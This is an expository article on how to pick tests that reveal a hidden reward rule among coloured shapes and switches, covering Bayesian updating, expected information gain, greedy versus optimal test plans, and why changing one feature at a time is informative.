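# How to choose tests that reveal a hidden rule, and why changing one feature at a time is informative

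## What is the problem, and what makes one test better than another?

Finding a hidden rule by testing is a basic problem in the theory of inquiry, the part of epistemology that deals with how to find things out. The rule determines which objects bring a reward, and the learner can discover it only by trying objects and seeing what happens. Psychologists have used such tasks since the 1950s to study how people form concepts, and statisticians study a more general form of the problem, called the design of experiments.

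Nine objects sit on a table, one for each combination of three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (square, circle, triangle). A learner picks up one object at a time, sees whether it earns a reward, and puts it back. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave language models a game of this kind in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*.

An *attribute* is a respect in which the objects differ, here colour or shape, and a *feature* is one value of an attribute, such as red or square. A *test* is a trial of one object. It is a *success* if the reward comes and a *failure* if it does not (older psychology papers write "positive instance" and "negative instance"). The hidden rule may be a *single-feature rule*, which rewards every object with one particular feature. For example, the rule "red" rewards all three red objects. A *conjunction*, or AND rule,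 rewards an object only if it has all of two or more particular features, so "red and square" rewards only one of the nine objects. A *disjunction*, or OR rule, rewards an object that has at least one of several features, so "red or square" rewards five of the nine. An attribute is *relevant* if the rule depends on it. Only colour is relevant to "red", while both colour and shape are relevant to "red and square".

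The same problem arises in everyday life. A person who falls ill after some meals but not others, and suspects an allergy, has to work out which ingredient is responsible. Here, the meals are the objects. Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019), in *Testing one or multiple*, describe a poorly labelled fuse box in a basement, where one of 20 switches controls the bedroom light and every test requires a trip down the stairs.

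### How an outcome strikes out rules

Before the first test, the learner has a set of rules that might be true, called the *hypothesis space*, and a probability for each rule. If the learner knows that a single feature decides the reward, there are six possible rules, one for each colour and one for each shape. If the learner knows that the rule combines a colour with a shape, there are nine, one for each of the nine objects. A learner with no reason to favour any rule gives them all the same probability, 1/6 in the first case and 1/9 in the second.

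Bayes' rule then fixes how these probabilities change. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, write it out for this kind of task. If the learner tries object $x$ and gets result $r$, the new probability of a rule $h$ is

$$P(h \mid r, x) = \frac{P(r \mid h, x)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(r \mid h', x)\,P(h')}$$

The term $P(r \mid h, x)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the result if $h$ were the true rule. In most of statistics it can take any value between 0 and 1. Here it is 1 if $h$ fits the result and 0 otherwise, because a rule without exceptions determines whether each object pays.

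Suppose the learner is looking for a single feature and picks up the red square, which gives a reward. The rules "red" and "square" both fit this result, and the probability of the other four drops to zero. The denominator in Bayes' rule is 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/3, so the two remaining rules each rise from 1/6 to 1/2. If the red square had given no reward, "red" and "square" would have been ruled out, and each of the other four rules would have risen from 1/6 to 1/4.

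Each result multiplies the probability of every surviving rule by the same factor, so it never favours one survivor over another, and all progress comes from eliminating rules. Navarro and Perfors point out that this is close to Karl Popper's picture of science, in which a single contrary observation is enough to refute a hypothesis while confirmation accumulates slowly. A first answer to what makes a test good, then, is that we can expect it to eliminate many rules.

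### How much a test can be expected to tell

To compare tests, the learner needs a measure of how uncertain they are. The usual choice is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P(h_i)\,\log_2 P(h_i)$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely rules. For $N$ equally likely rules the entropy is $\log_2 N$, so the learner with six single-feature rules starts at 2.585 bits and the learner with nine conjunctions starts at 3.170 bits. When only one rule is left, the entropy is zero.

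The information that a result brings is the drop in entropy from before the test to after it. The trouble is that the learner has to choose the test before seeing the result. The way round this is to average over the possible results, weighting each by how likely it is. If $p$ is the chance of success on object $x$, the *expected information gain* is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H_{\text{before}} - \big[\,p\,H_{\text{after success}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{after failure}}\,\big]$$

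The statistician Lindley introduced this way of valuing experiments in 1956, for cases where the experimenter wants to learn about the world and has no particular decision to make. According to the review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), it is still the most common objective in Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that picks experiments by their expected usefulness.

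For the red square, two of the six single-feature rules predict success, so $p$ is 1/3. Success would leave two rules (1 bit) and failure would leave four (2 bits). The average remaining uncertainty is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2, or 1.667 bits. The expected gain is the initial 2.585 bits minus 1.667, or 0.918 bits.

There is a quicker route to the same number. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, set out the two equivalent forms of expected information gain. One is the form above, the expected drop in uncertainty about the rule. The other starts from uncertainty about the result:

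$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(\text{result}) - \text{average over rules of } H(\text{result, if that rule is true})$$

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a person by asking questions. If the player asks whether the person is European, the answer is hard to predict (0.97 bits of uncertainty) but would be fairly clear to anyone who knew who the person was (0.17 bits). The difference, 0.80 bits, is how much the player can expect to learn. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as hard to predict (0.89 bits), but it stays hard to predict even when one knows who the person is (0.88 bits). The player can expect to learn only 0.01 bits from asking, which shows that a question can have a very uncertain answer and still be practically worthless.

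With coloured shapes and a rule without exceptions, that cannot happen. Anyone who knew the rule would know the result of every test, so the second term is zero. What the learner can expect to find out about the rule is exactly how unsure they are about the result. For a result that is either success or failure, this depends on $p$ alone:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(p) = -p\,\log_2 p - (1-p)\,\log_2(1-p)$$

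This is the binary entropy function, which MacKay plots in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. It is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and rises smoothly to its maximum of one bit at $p = 1/2$. The table gives its value for the first test in four versions of the game, and what we would learn from each result.

| Objects, and rules the learner considers | Chance of success $p$ | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Expected gain $H(p)$ |
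|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 colours × 2 shapes, single features | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 colours × 3 shapes, single features | 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| 4 colours × 4 shapes, single features | 1/4 | 2 | 0.415 | 0.811 |
| 3 colours × 3 shapes, colour-and-shape conjunctions | 1/9 | 3.170 | 0.170 | 0.503 |

### Why an even chance is best

The bottom row of the table shows why a test that is unlikely to succeed is a poor choice. When the rule is a conjunction, picking the right object on the first try would identify the rule, a gain of 3.170 bits, but this happens only one time in nine. The other eight times, the learner eliminates one rule and still has eight left, a gain of 0.170 bits. The average gain is therefore only about half a bit. A test that is almost sure to succeed is also a poor choice, because the learner usually sees the expected result and learns little from it. When success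 and failure are equally likely, either result removes half of the probability.

Navarro and Perfors compare a query that fits 1% of the possible rules with one that fits half of them. The first has a 1% chance of eliminating 99% of the rules and a 99% chance of eliminating 1%. The second eliminates half the rules whatever the answer. On average, the first query provides 0.08 bits of information and the second provides 1 bit.

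"Half" here means half of the probability, which need not be half of the rules. Suppose the learner hears a rumour that red objects succeed, and gives "red" a probability of 1/2 and the other five single-feature rules 1/10 each. The red square and the blue circle each fit two of the six rules, so they were equally good tests before the rumour. Now the red square has a 0.6 chance of success and an expected gain of 0.971 bits, while the blue circle has a 0.2 chance and an expected gain of 0.722 bits.

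A test with only two possible results has an expected gain of at most one bit. Identifying one of six equally likely rules takes 2.585 bits, so no strategy can always finish in two tests. Whether a learner can get near this lower limit depends on which tests are available, and this task is more restrictive than Twenty Questions. A player of Twenty Questions may ask anything with a yes-or-no answer, so some question will usually divide the candidates about evenly. Here, the learner cannot ask whether the rule is about colour. Every question must have the form "does this object satisfy the rule?", as in the number-rule game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, which Navarro and Perfors take as their model. Each of the nine objects available for the first test fits exactly two of the six single-feature rules, so the expected gain from that test cannot exceed 0.918 bits.

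Expected information gain also differs from expected reward. Once the red square has given a reward, picking it up again will certainly give another but teach the learner nothing, because $p$ is 1 and $H(1)$ is 0. Someone who wanted to collect rewards might well keep picking it up, but the learner here wants to know the rule and uses the reward only as a signal.

A learner need not use entropy and could instead try to minimise the number of tests directly. Coenen and colleagues note that other measures of information favour a different test only in fringe cases, which do not arise in the switch problems they study. The more serious limitation is that expected information gain, as they use it, accounts only for the next test. A learner who always picks the test with the highest expected gain, without planning further ahead, is a *greedy learner*. After each result, a greedy learner updates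 the probabilities, recalculates the gains and picks again.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The simple formula $H(p)$, and the clean elimination behind it, rest on four assumptions.

1. There is no noise. An object that satisfies the rule always pays, and no other object ever does. If the table sometimes paid out by mistake, a failure would make "red" less probable without ruling it out.
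2. The rule stays fixed. A rule with probability zero can never recover under Bayes' rule, since zero times anything is zero, so a learner who had struck out "blue" would be helpless if the rule later changed to "blue".
3. The learner can recombine features freely. If every red object were square and every square object red, the rules "red" and "square" would agree about every possible test, and the last bit of uncertainty would be out of reach. *One-factor-at-a-time testing*, in which the learner changes a single attribute of an object and keeps the rest fixed, depends on this assumption too. Allergy sufferers run into the difficulty when two ingredients nearly always come in the same dish.
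4. The true rule is somewhere in the hypothesis space.

The fourth of these is the easiest to overlook. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as the learner's model matches reality, and they accept that rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate model. The table of nine shows how a mismatch can mislead the learner. Suppose the true rule is "red and square", but the learner considers only single features. The red square fits the rule, which leaves "red" and "square" as candidates. The learner then tries the red circle, an ideal test with an expected gain of one bit. It doesn't fit, so only "square" remains. The entropy is now zero and every further test has an expected gain of zero, so a learner who follows the formula stops, certain of the wrong rule. Testing the blue square would have exposed the mistake, because "square" predicts that it fits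 and it doesn't.

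## How does an ideal learner choose each test?

When those four assumptions hold, a greedy learner can calculate every move in a game. We can follow its moves in two games. Game 1 uses the nine objects on the table and rewards a single feature, so there are six possible rules. Game 2 adds a third attribute, texture (smooth, rough or striped), and rewards a pair of features, such as "red and square" or "red and smooth". Sawyer and colleagues gave language models both kinds of rule.

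### Game 1: one rewarding feature

All nine objects are equally good first tests because each has the expected gain of 0.918 bits calculated earlier. Say the learner picks up the red square.

If it brings a reward, only "red" and "square" remain possible. Testing the red circle would then show which is right, because it brings a reward only if the rule is "red". The blue square would work just as well. Testing the green triangle would be a waste, because it would bring no reward under either rule.

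If the red square fails, the four remaining rules are "blue", "green", "circle" and "triangle". Some objects are now more informative to test than others. The blue circle fits two of the four rules, so its expected gain is 1 bit. The red circle fits only one, because "red" has been ruled out, so its expected gain is 0.811 bits. Including a feature that has been ruled out leaves less room on the object for features that could still be the rule. Testing the blue circle leaves two rules whatever the result, and a third test decides between them.

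The learner therefore finishes in two tests a third of the time and in three tests otherwise, for an average of 2.67 tests. Choosing the red circle instead of the blue circle after a failure would raise the average to 2.83.

No strategy can average less than 2.67 tests. Two tests produce at most four different patterns of results, so the best possible arrangement identifies two rules after two tests and the other four after three. The first test's shortfall from a full bit therefore doesn't raise the average here. The same is true of a panel of six switches, one of which works a light. Flipping three switches together gains a full bit from the first test and flipping two gains only 0.918 bits, but both lead to an average of 2.67 tests. Coenen and colleagues computed optimal plans for such panels and also found that splits slightly off the half were often as good as an exact half.

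As Rainforth and colleagues note, the expected gains of successive tests add up. In Game 1, the first test contributes 0.918 bits and the second 1 bit. The learner needs the third test only two-thirds of the time, and it gives 1 bit when used, so it adds 0.667 bits on average. The sum is 2.585 bits, exactly the uncertainty at the start. Every strategy that ends with the right rule gains this same total, and strategies differ only in how many tests they take to do so.

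Suppose the red square and the blue circle have both failed, which leaves "green" and "triangle" as possible rules. The green triangle would certainly bring a reward, so the learner would learn nothing from picking it. The green circle would bring a reward only if the rule is "green". If it fails, the learner knows the rule is "triangle", even without having seen a reward.

### Game 2: a rewarding pair

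With three attributes, the two that matter can be chosen in three ways, and each choice allows nine pairs of values, so there are 27 possible rules and 4.755 bits of uncertainty. There are also 27 objects. Each object contains three pairs of values and so fits three of the 27 rules. The smooth red square, for example, fits red–square, red–smooth and smooth–square. Testing any object therefore has a 1/9 chance of success and an expected information gain of 0.503 bits.

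If the smooth red square succeeds, three rules remain possible: "red and square", "red and smooth", and "smooth and square". The learner should now change one attribute. A rough red square fits only "red and square", so testing it has a 1/3 chance of success and an expected gain of 0.918 bits. Success identifies the rule. Failure means that texture matters, and testing a smooth red circle then separates the other two rules. This takes one test a third of the time and two otherwise, or 1.67 on average. Changing two attributes at once would be useless because a rough red circle, for example, fits none of the three rules and is certain to fail.

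Now suppose the smooth red square fails, as it does eight times out of nine. The learner again wants an object that fits as many live rules as possible, but here it needs new pairs of features, even if some individual features repeat. The rough red circle reuses red but still contains three untried pairs. The rough red square reuses red and square together, a pair that has already failed, so it fits only two live rules.

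This matters because, with three values per attribute, only three objects can be completely different from one another. A learner can still cover all 27 pairs of features with nine objects, no two of which share more than one feature. The learner can build this set by taking the nine combinations of colour and shape and giving each a texture, so that every texture appears once with each colour and once with each shape. This arrangement is called a Latin square. A learner who tests these objects in turn has a 1/9 chance of success on the first test, 1/8 on the second, and so on up to 1/2 on the eighth.

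On average, it takes 4.89 tests to get down to three rules and another 1.67 to separate those, for a total of 6.56. Because no object fits more than three rules, one can work backwards from the last few rules to show that no strategy has a lower average.

### Change everything, then change one thing

Sawyer and colleagues describe the best play in their game as two phases, which correspond to the search and isolation phases here. In their example, the hidden rule is "red". A blue toy fails, so the next test should have entirely new features, such as a yellow sphere. When a red box succeeds, the learner changes one feature and tries a red sphere or a green box.

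The seemingly opposite policies of the two phases both come from bringing the chance of success as close to one half as the objects allow. Before any success, the chance is usually too low because each object fits only a few of the many remaining rules, so the learner raises it by filling the object with untried candidates. After a success, the remaining rules all describe features of the object that succeeded. An identical object is certain to succeed, and one that differs in every way is certain to fail. The useful tests therefore change only some of the successful object's attributes, and in these two games it is best to change just one.

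The two phases are slightly wrong as a rule of thumb, though. A learner who tested only objects with entirely new features until one worked would pick up the green triangle at the end of Game 1, and would run out of objects to try after three in Game 2.

### Is the best next test part of the best plan?

Looking only one test ahead does no harm in Game 1, but it can in Game 2, because many tests tie for the highest gain and the formula gives no way to choose among them. Suppose a learner tries the smooth red square, the smooth blue circle, the rough green triangle, the striped red circle and the striped blue square, and all five fail. Each object fitted three of the remaining rules when it was tested, which is the most any object can fit. But 12 rules now remain, and no object fits more than two of them. A learner who kept to the nine planned objects would also have 12 rules left after five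 failures, but some objects would still fit three of them. That learner needs 3.92 more tests on average, compared with at least 4.33 for the first learner.

A greedy learner can also need more tests on average than one that plans ahead, even when no tests tie for first choice. Suppose one of eight switches works a light, and the learner can turn on only these groups: 1-2-3-4, 1-2-3, 4-5, 1-6 and 2-7. The greedy learner starts with 1-2-3-4, which splits the candidates evenly and gains a full bit. Four candidates remain, and every other group separates at most one of them from the other three, so the learner needs 3.25 tests on average. A planner starts with 1-2-3, which gains only 0.954 bits. If the light comes on, the groups 1-6 and 2-7 can identify the right switch among the three candidates. If it stays off, the group 4-5 divides the other five into two and three. The planner needs 3.125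 tests on average.

The loss here is only an eighth of a test, but its cause is general. A test changes how useful the other tests will be, and the expected gain of the next test doesn't include this effect. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) uses this to construct much worse cases. In one, there are $2n+1$ rules, some far more probable than others. A good plan identifies the true rule in fewer than 3 tests on average, while the greedy learner needs at least $n/2$. With 201 rules, the greedy learner needs at least 50 tests. When all rules are equally likely, the gap in Dasgupta's examples is smaller, but it still grows slowly with the number of rules.

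One remedy is to work out the best complete plan in advance. Such a plan is a decision tree, which specifies what to test first and what to test after each result until one rule remains. Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, proved that no method can find the best tree for every set of rules and tests in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Small games such as these two are still easy to solve, because the difficulty arises as the lists of rules and tests grow.

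Greedy choice comes with a guarantee. Dasgupta proved that if the best plan needs $Q^*$ tests on average, the greedy learner needs at most

$$4\,Q^*\,\ln\frac{1}{\min_h P(h)}$$

For equally likely rules, the factor is 4 times the natural logarithm of the number of rules. The proof starts from the fact that if a good plan finishes quickly, at least one available test must remove a sizeable share of the probability. The greedy learner's first test removes at least as much.

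To continue the argument past the first test, Dasgupta needed a measure of a test's benefit that never rises as the learner finds out more. The expected amount of probability that a test removes, measured as a share of the original total, meets this requirement. In Game 1, it falls for the blue circle from 0.444 at the start to 0.333 after the red square has failed. Expected information gain doesn't meet the requirement, because for the same test it rises from 0.918 bits to 1 bit.

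Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, turned this property into a general theory. Write $\Delta(x \mid \psi)$ for the expected benefit of test $x$ after results $\psi$. A problem is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(x \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(x \mid \psi') \quad \text{whenever } \psi' \text{ contains all the results in } \psi \text{ and perhaps more}$$

Tests have diminishing returns, meaning that putting off a test never makes it more valuable. Golovin and Krause showed that greedy choice does nearly as well as possible in many problems with this property, including where to place sensors that may fail and whom to give free samples in a marketing campaign. For finding a hidden rule, their bound of $(\ln(1/\min_h P(h)) + 1)^2$ times the best average is weaker than Dasgupta's. They accept this because their argument extends more easily, for instance to tests with different costs.

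Such guarantees rule out very poor performance in large problems but are little help in predicting ordinary performance in small ones. For the 27 rules of Game 2, Dasgupta's factor is 13.2 and Golovin and Krause's is 18.5. In its survey of results, *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) lists a tighter factor for equally likely rules and tests with two outcomes. That factor is the natural logarithm of the number of rules, which is 3.3 here. But a greedy learner who breaks ties well in Game 2 matches the best plan exactly.

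They are also close to the best that theory allows. Szyfelbein (2026) reports in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* that no efficient method can beat a logarithmic factor in most versions of the problem. The known exception is minimizing the average number of tests when rules are equally likely, tests cost the same and each test has a fixed number of outcomes. Games 1 and 2 both meet these conditions, so greedy choice has a guarantee there that grows a little more slowly than the logarithm. Szyfelbein's method looks for a low-cost set of tests that would together split the possible rules into small enough groups. It runs those tests until the rules are split that far, then repeats the process on the rules that remain.

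### When the goal changes, so does the best test

Expected information gain is one of several ways to score a test. The table applies six measures to Game 1 just after the red square has failed, when the rule could still be "blue", "green", "circle" or "triangle".

| Measure | Blue circle | Blue square | Red square again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain, in bits | 1 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Rules eliminated, on average | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
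| Rules eliminated, at worst | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in the chance of naming the rule correctly | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance of a reward | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Certainty about the result | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The top three measures agree here. They always do when the rules are equally likely and there are only two results, because all three are highest for an even split. Zhuo and Nagarajan divide the average number of rules eliminated by the cost of the test. If the blue circle cost twice as much to try as the blue square, it would score 1 and the blue square would score 1.5, so the learner should try the blue square.

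The fourth measure is called probability gain. Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015), in *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty*, mention it as an alternative to information gain that can favour different tests. Here the blue circle and the blue square score equally on it. With $N$ equally likely rules, a guess is right with probability $1/N$. Any test that could go either way raises this to $2/N$ on average, however unevenly it splits the rules. A learner with one test left before answering can therefore choose either object. The even split is better only if there will be time for more tests.

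Markant and colleagues include the last measure, certainty about the result, to model people who look for confirmation. It ranks the three objects in exactly the wrong order for learning.

A learner who wants only rewards can keep picking up the red square once it has given one, and has no reason to go through the isolation phase. If the red square and the blue circle have both failed, this learner should choose the green triangle, which is certain to give a reward, while a learner trying to find the rule would choose the green circle. This difference affects how to interpret scores, because in the text version of their game, Sawyer and colleagues counted how often a model found a rewarding object within a fixed number of steps, which a model can do even if it can't name the rule.

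In the three-dimensional version, the machine consumes each correct object, and an episode ends only when all three correct objects are gone or time runs out. The learner can't reuse a correct object, so knowing the rule helps it find the others. After the machine consumes the red square, the red circle has a 1/2 chance of success, and no remaining object has a better chance. Testing the red circle also identifies the rule, so seeking rewards and seeking information lead to the same choice.

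### When to stop and guess

If each test costs something, the learner also has to decide whether another one is worth the price. Coenen and colleagues set this up as a problem to solve backwards from the end. Let the prize for the right answer be $r$, the cost of a test $c$, and the number of surviving rules $x$. The value of the learner's position is

$$V(x) = \max\left\{\frac{r}{x},\; E[V(x')] - c\right\}$$

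where the first term is the value of guessing now and the second is the value of making the best test and continuing with the $x'$ rules that survive it.

Take Game 1 with a prize of 1. When two rules are left, a guess is worth 1/2 and a test followed by the right answer is worth $1-c$, so the learner should test if $c$ is below 0.5. With four rules left, a guess is worth 1/4 and testing until one rule is left is worth $1-2c$, so the limit falls to 0.375. At the start, the values are 1/6 and $1-2.67c$, and the limit is 0.3125. If the first test is worth paying for, all the later ones are too, so the best policy is either to test until one rule is left or to guess at once. Testing has increasing returns because a test that raises the chance of a correct answer from 1/2 to 1 adds more than one that raises it from 1/6 to 1/3.

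Stopping partway can make sense when tests cost more relative to the prize. Coenen and colleagues consider panels on which one switch is broken and the best test tries one switch at a time. Each test deducts from the prize an amount equal to the original prize divided by the number of switches. An optimal planner could stop and guess after two unsuccessful tests on a panel of four switches, four on a panel of six, or eight on a panel of ten. By then two candidates remain, and one more test would use up half of the remaining prize, the same amount the learner would lose on average by guessing.

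A learner who cares only about certain objects may also be able to stop before finding the whole rule. In Game 1, once the red square has succeeded, the learner knows that the green circle will fail, even though the rule could still be "red" or "square". Rainforth and colleagues report a similar criticism of active learning, in which a machine learning program chooses which examples a person should label. The usual Bayesian score for choosing examples measures information about the model's parameters, but users generally want good predictions.

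### The same problem in statistics

According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley made the information measure part of a broader theory in 1972. In that theory, the experimenter states how useful each possible outcome would be, averages over the outcomes weighted by their probability, and picks the experiment with the highest expected utility. The same calculation covers naming the rule, collecting rewards and saving on tests, with a different utility for each goal.

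*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives Lindley's measure from scoring rules, which grade a forecaster on the probability given to what turns out to be true. If the grade is the logarithm of that probability, the value of an experiment is its expected information gain. If the forecaster instead gets one point for naming the right rule and zero otherwise, the expected improvement in score is the probability gain in the table above.

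Much of the classical work on experimental design concerns experiments planned in full before any results are seen. In Game 1, a learner who plans this way needs four objects to be sure of finding the rule, for example the red circle, the red triangle, the blue square and the green square. Each of the six rules predicts a different pattern of successes across these four, and no set of three objects can distinguish all six rules. A learner who can choose each object after seeing the previous result never needs more than three tests.

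### When there are too many rules to list

Everything so far assumes that the learner can list all the rules and count how many fit an object. With 20 attributes and rules of any form, this is infeasible. But the learner needs only the chance of success $p$, which it can estimate from a sample. For example, it can draw a thousand surviving rules at random and put the share that predict a reward into $H(p)$. The hard part is then drawing rules that fit all the results so far.

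When the results are measurements on a continuous scale, a simple poll is not enough. The usual estimate of expected information gain needs a second round of sampling inside the first, to work out how likely each simulated result was overall. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the amount of computation grows with the product of the two sample sizes, which for a long time kept the method out of practical use. Newer techniques fit an approximate formula for this overall probability once and reuse it, so the computation for the two steps adds instead of multiplying. The goal is still to maximise expected information gain, as in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026), which deals with finite lists of candidate experiments and computationally demanding simulations.

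Another approach is to do most of the computing before the experiment starts. In deep adaptive design, which Rainforth and colleagues review, a neural network trains on many simulated experiments and learns to choose the next test directly from the results so far. The training maximises the information from the whole series of tests, so the network can learn to choose a poor first test that makes better ones possible later. In the trials they cite, the network chose better tests than greedy methods did and took almost no time.

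A learner can consider every possible yes-or-no rule without listing them all. In *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees*, Huang and Jin (2025) describe all the possible rules with one logical formula. For each object the learner might try, a program estimates how many rules predict success and how many predict failure. The learner then picks the object with the most even estimated split. In their worked example, which has three yes-or-no attributes, the number of candidate rules falls from 432 to 216, 108, 72, 35, 17, 9 and finally 1.

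That took seven tests. Three yes-or-no attributes allow only eight different objects, so the learner tried nearly all of them. The largest problem has about $2 \times 10^{15}$ candidate rules but only five attributes, so it has only 32 objects. The method lets a learner choose sensibly among far more rules than anyone could list, but it saves many tests only when there are many more objects than tests.

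## Why is changing one feature at a time informative?

In both games, the learner's best move after a first success was to change one attribute of the object that had just brought the reward. Psychologists call this strategy conservative focusing. We can't conclude from two small games that it is a good policy in general, and sometimes it isn't. But in one case, no strategy can beat it, however many attributes the objects have.

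### One change, one bit

Suppose an object with $n$ attributes has brought a reward, and the learner knows that the rule is a conjunction, possibly of just one feature. The object must have every feature that the rule requires, so the learner only has to find out which of its $n$ attributes are relevant. Let each attribute be relevant with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Then all $2^n$ sets of relevant attributes are equally likely (including the empty set, for which every object brings a reward), and the learner starts with $n$ bits of uncertainty.

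The learner now changes $k$ attributes and keeps the rest fixed. The new object succeeds only if none of the $k$ attributes is relevant, which has probability $(1/2)^k$. Since the rule has no exceptions, the expected gain is the binary entropy of that probability:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(k) = H\!\left(2^{-k}\right)$$

For a single change this is $H(1/2)$, or exactly 1 bit, the most that any test with two results can give.

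The results of different single changes are also independent. The result of changing the colour depends only on whether colour is relevant, which we assume is independent of whether shape is relevant. After the colour test, the chance that shape is relevant is still 1/2, so the shape test also provides a full bit. Together, the $n$ tests provide $n$ bits, which removes all the initial uncertainty. No strategy can identify the rule in fewer than $n$ tests on average, because no test provides more than one bit on average.

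With three attributes, a success with the smooth red square leaves eight possible rules. If the rough red square also succeeds, texture is irrelevant and four rules remain. If the smooth blue square fails, colour is relevant and two remain. If the smooth red circle then fails, the rule is "red and square". The learner could choose all three tests in advance and run them in any order. Replacing red with green would work as well as replacing it with blue, since either test fails if the rule requires red.

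Changing more attributes at once gains less:

| Attributes changed | Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.415 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.193 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.093 | 0.337 |

A success after four changes shows that all four attributes are irrelevant, but it happens only one time in 16. Otherwise the learner finds out only that at least one of the four is relevant, which was already very likely. If the learner changes colour and shape together and the object fails, the relevant attribute could be colour, shape or both, and changing colour alone then gives only 0.918 bits of information. Starting with the double change takes 2.25 tests on average to settle both attributes, compared with 2 for single changes.

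The proof depends heavily on the figure of 1/2, which means the learner expects half the attributes to matter. If the learner expected only one in 20 to matter, changing a single attribute would almost always leave the result the same and would provide only 0.286 bits on average. Changing several attributes together would then be better, as in group testing, where one test covers many candidates.

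### When two changes teach nothing

Sometimes the learner knows how many attributes are relevant, as in Game 2, where two of the three were. Game 2 is the strongest case for changing one attribute at a time. Any two attributes include a relevant one, so changing two is certain to fail and gives the learner no information, while changing one gives 0.918 bits.

More generally, if $r$ of the $n$ attributes are relevant and every set of $r$ is equally likely, an object with $m$ changes succeeds with probability

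$$\binom{n-m}{r} \Big/ \binom{n}{r}$$

A test gives no information when the number of changed attributes, $m$, exceeds the number of irrelevant attributes, $n-r$. If the rule depends on two of four attributes, changing one gives 1 bit, changing two gives 0.650 bits, and changing three gives nothing.

### The starting point matters

The reasoning so far assumes that the learner starts from a success. Suppose instead that the rule is "red and square" and the learner starts from the smooth blue circle, which fails because it is neither red nor square. The smooth red circle fails because it isn't square, and the smooth blue square fails because it isn't red. With three values per attribute, six objects are one change away from the smooth blue circle, and all six fail.

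These failures still give some information to a learner who keeps count of the remaining possibilities. In Game 2, the smooth blue circle's failure leaves 24 possible pairs. An object one change away fits two of them, so testing it has an expected gain of 0.414 bits, less than half the expected gain from a single change after a success. A learner who tests all six such objects never sees the outcome change.

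A failure that lacks only one needed feature is a better place to start, but it is still awkward because the learner has to find the right value as well as the right attribute. If the rule needs red, changing the smooth blue square to red brings the reward, but changing it to green does not, even though colour matters. Starting from a success is easier because changing red to any other colour loses the reward.

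Theoretical computer science has a measure for this difference between starting points. Replace the objects with a row of $n$ switches, each on (1) or off (0), and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the setting $x$ brings the reward and 0 if it doesn't. Such an $f$ is a Boolean function. Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2010), in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*, call a switch sensitive at $x$ if flipping it alone changes the outcome. The *sensitivity* of $f$ at $x$ is the number of such switches:

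$$s(f,x) = \#\{\, i : f(x \oplus e_i) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

where $x \oplus e_i$ is the setting $x$ with switch $i$ flipped. The idea comes from work by Cook, Dwork and Reischuk on how many steps a parallel computer needs to calculate a function.

For a conjunction of $r$ switches, the sensitivity is $r$ at every success, because turning off any of the $r$ switches loses the reward. It is 1 at a near miss, where exactly one needed switch is off, and 0 where two or more are off. One-factor-at-a-time testing therefore reveals all the relevant switches from a success, one from a near miss, and none from any other starting point. When the conjunction is long, most starting points reveal none. For example, five relevant switches have 32 settings, and at 26 of them no single flip changes the outcome.

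Flipping several switches together can change the outcome even when flipping any one of them alone does not. *Block sensitivity*, which the computer scientist Noam Nisan introduced in 1989, is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of switches such that flipping every switch in any one group changes the outcome. If exactly two needed switches are off, the sensitivity is 0 because no single flip brings the reward, but the block sensitivity is 1 because flipping both does.

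One might worry that some rules respond to groups of changes while being almost blind to single changes at every possible starting point. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, ruled this out, settling a question that had been open for almost thirty years. If $s(f)$ and $bs(f)$ are the highest sensitivity and block sensitivity that a rule reaches at any setting, then

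$$bs(f) \le s(f)^4$$

A rule with a block sensitivity of 100 million must therefore have some setting at which at least 100 single flips change the outcome. The best earlier bound was exponential and guaranteed only 18 such flips.

In the proof, the $2^n$ settings are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and an edge joins any two that differ in one switch. Half of the corners can be chosen so that no edge joins any two of them. Huang showed that in any set with one more corner than half, some corner has at least $\sqrt{n}$ neighbours in the set, and earlier results connected this fact to sensitivity. The theorem guarantees that a good starting point exists for a learner, but it does not identify that point.

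### For OR rules, start from a failure

For an OR rule, the good starting point is the opposite one, with every switch off. Suppose a light comes on if at least one of several unknown switches is on. The light starts out off, and turning on one switch at a time shows exactly which ones can light it. If each switch is relevant with chance 1/2, each test gains 1 bit, by the same proof as before. If every switch started on instead, turning one off would change nothing as long as another relevant switch was still on.

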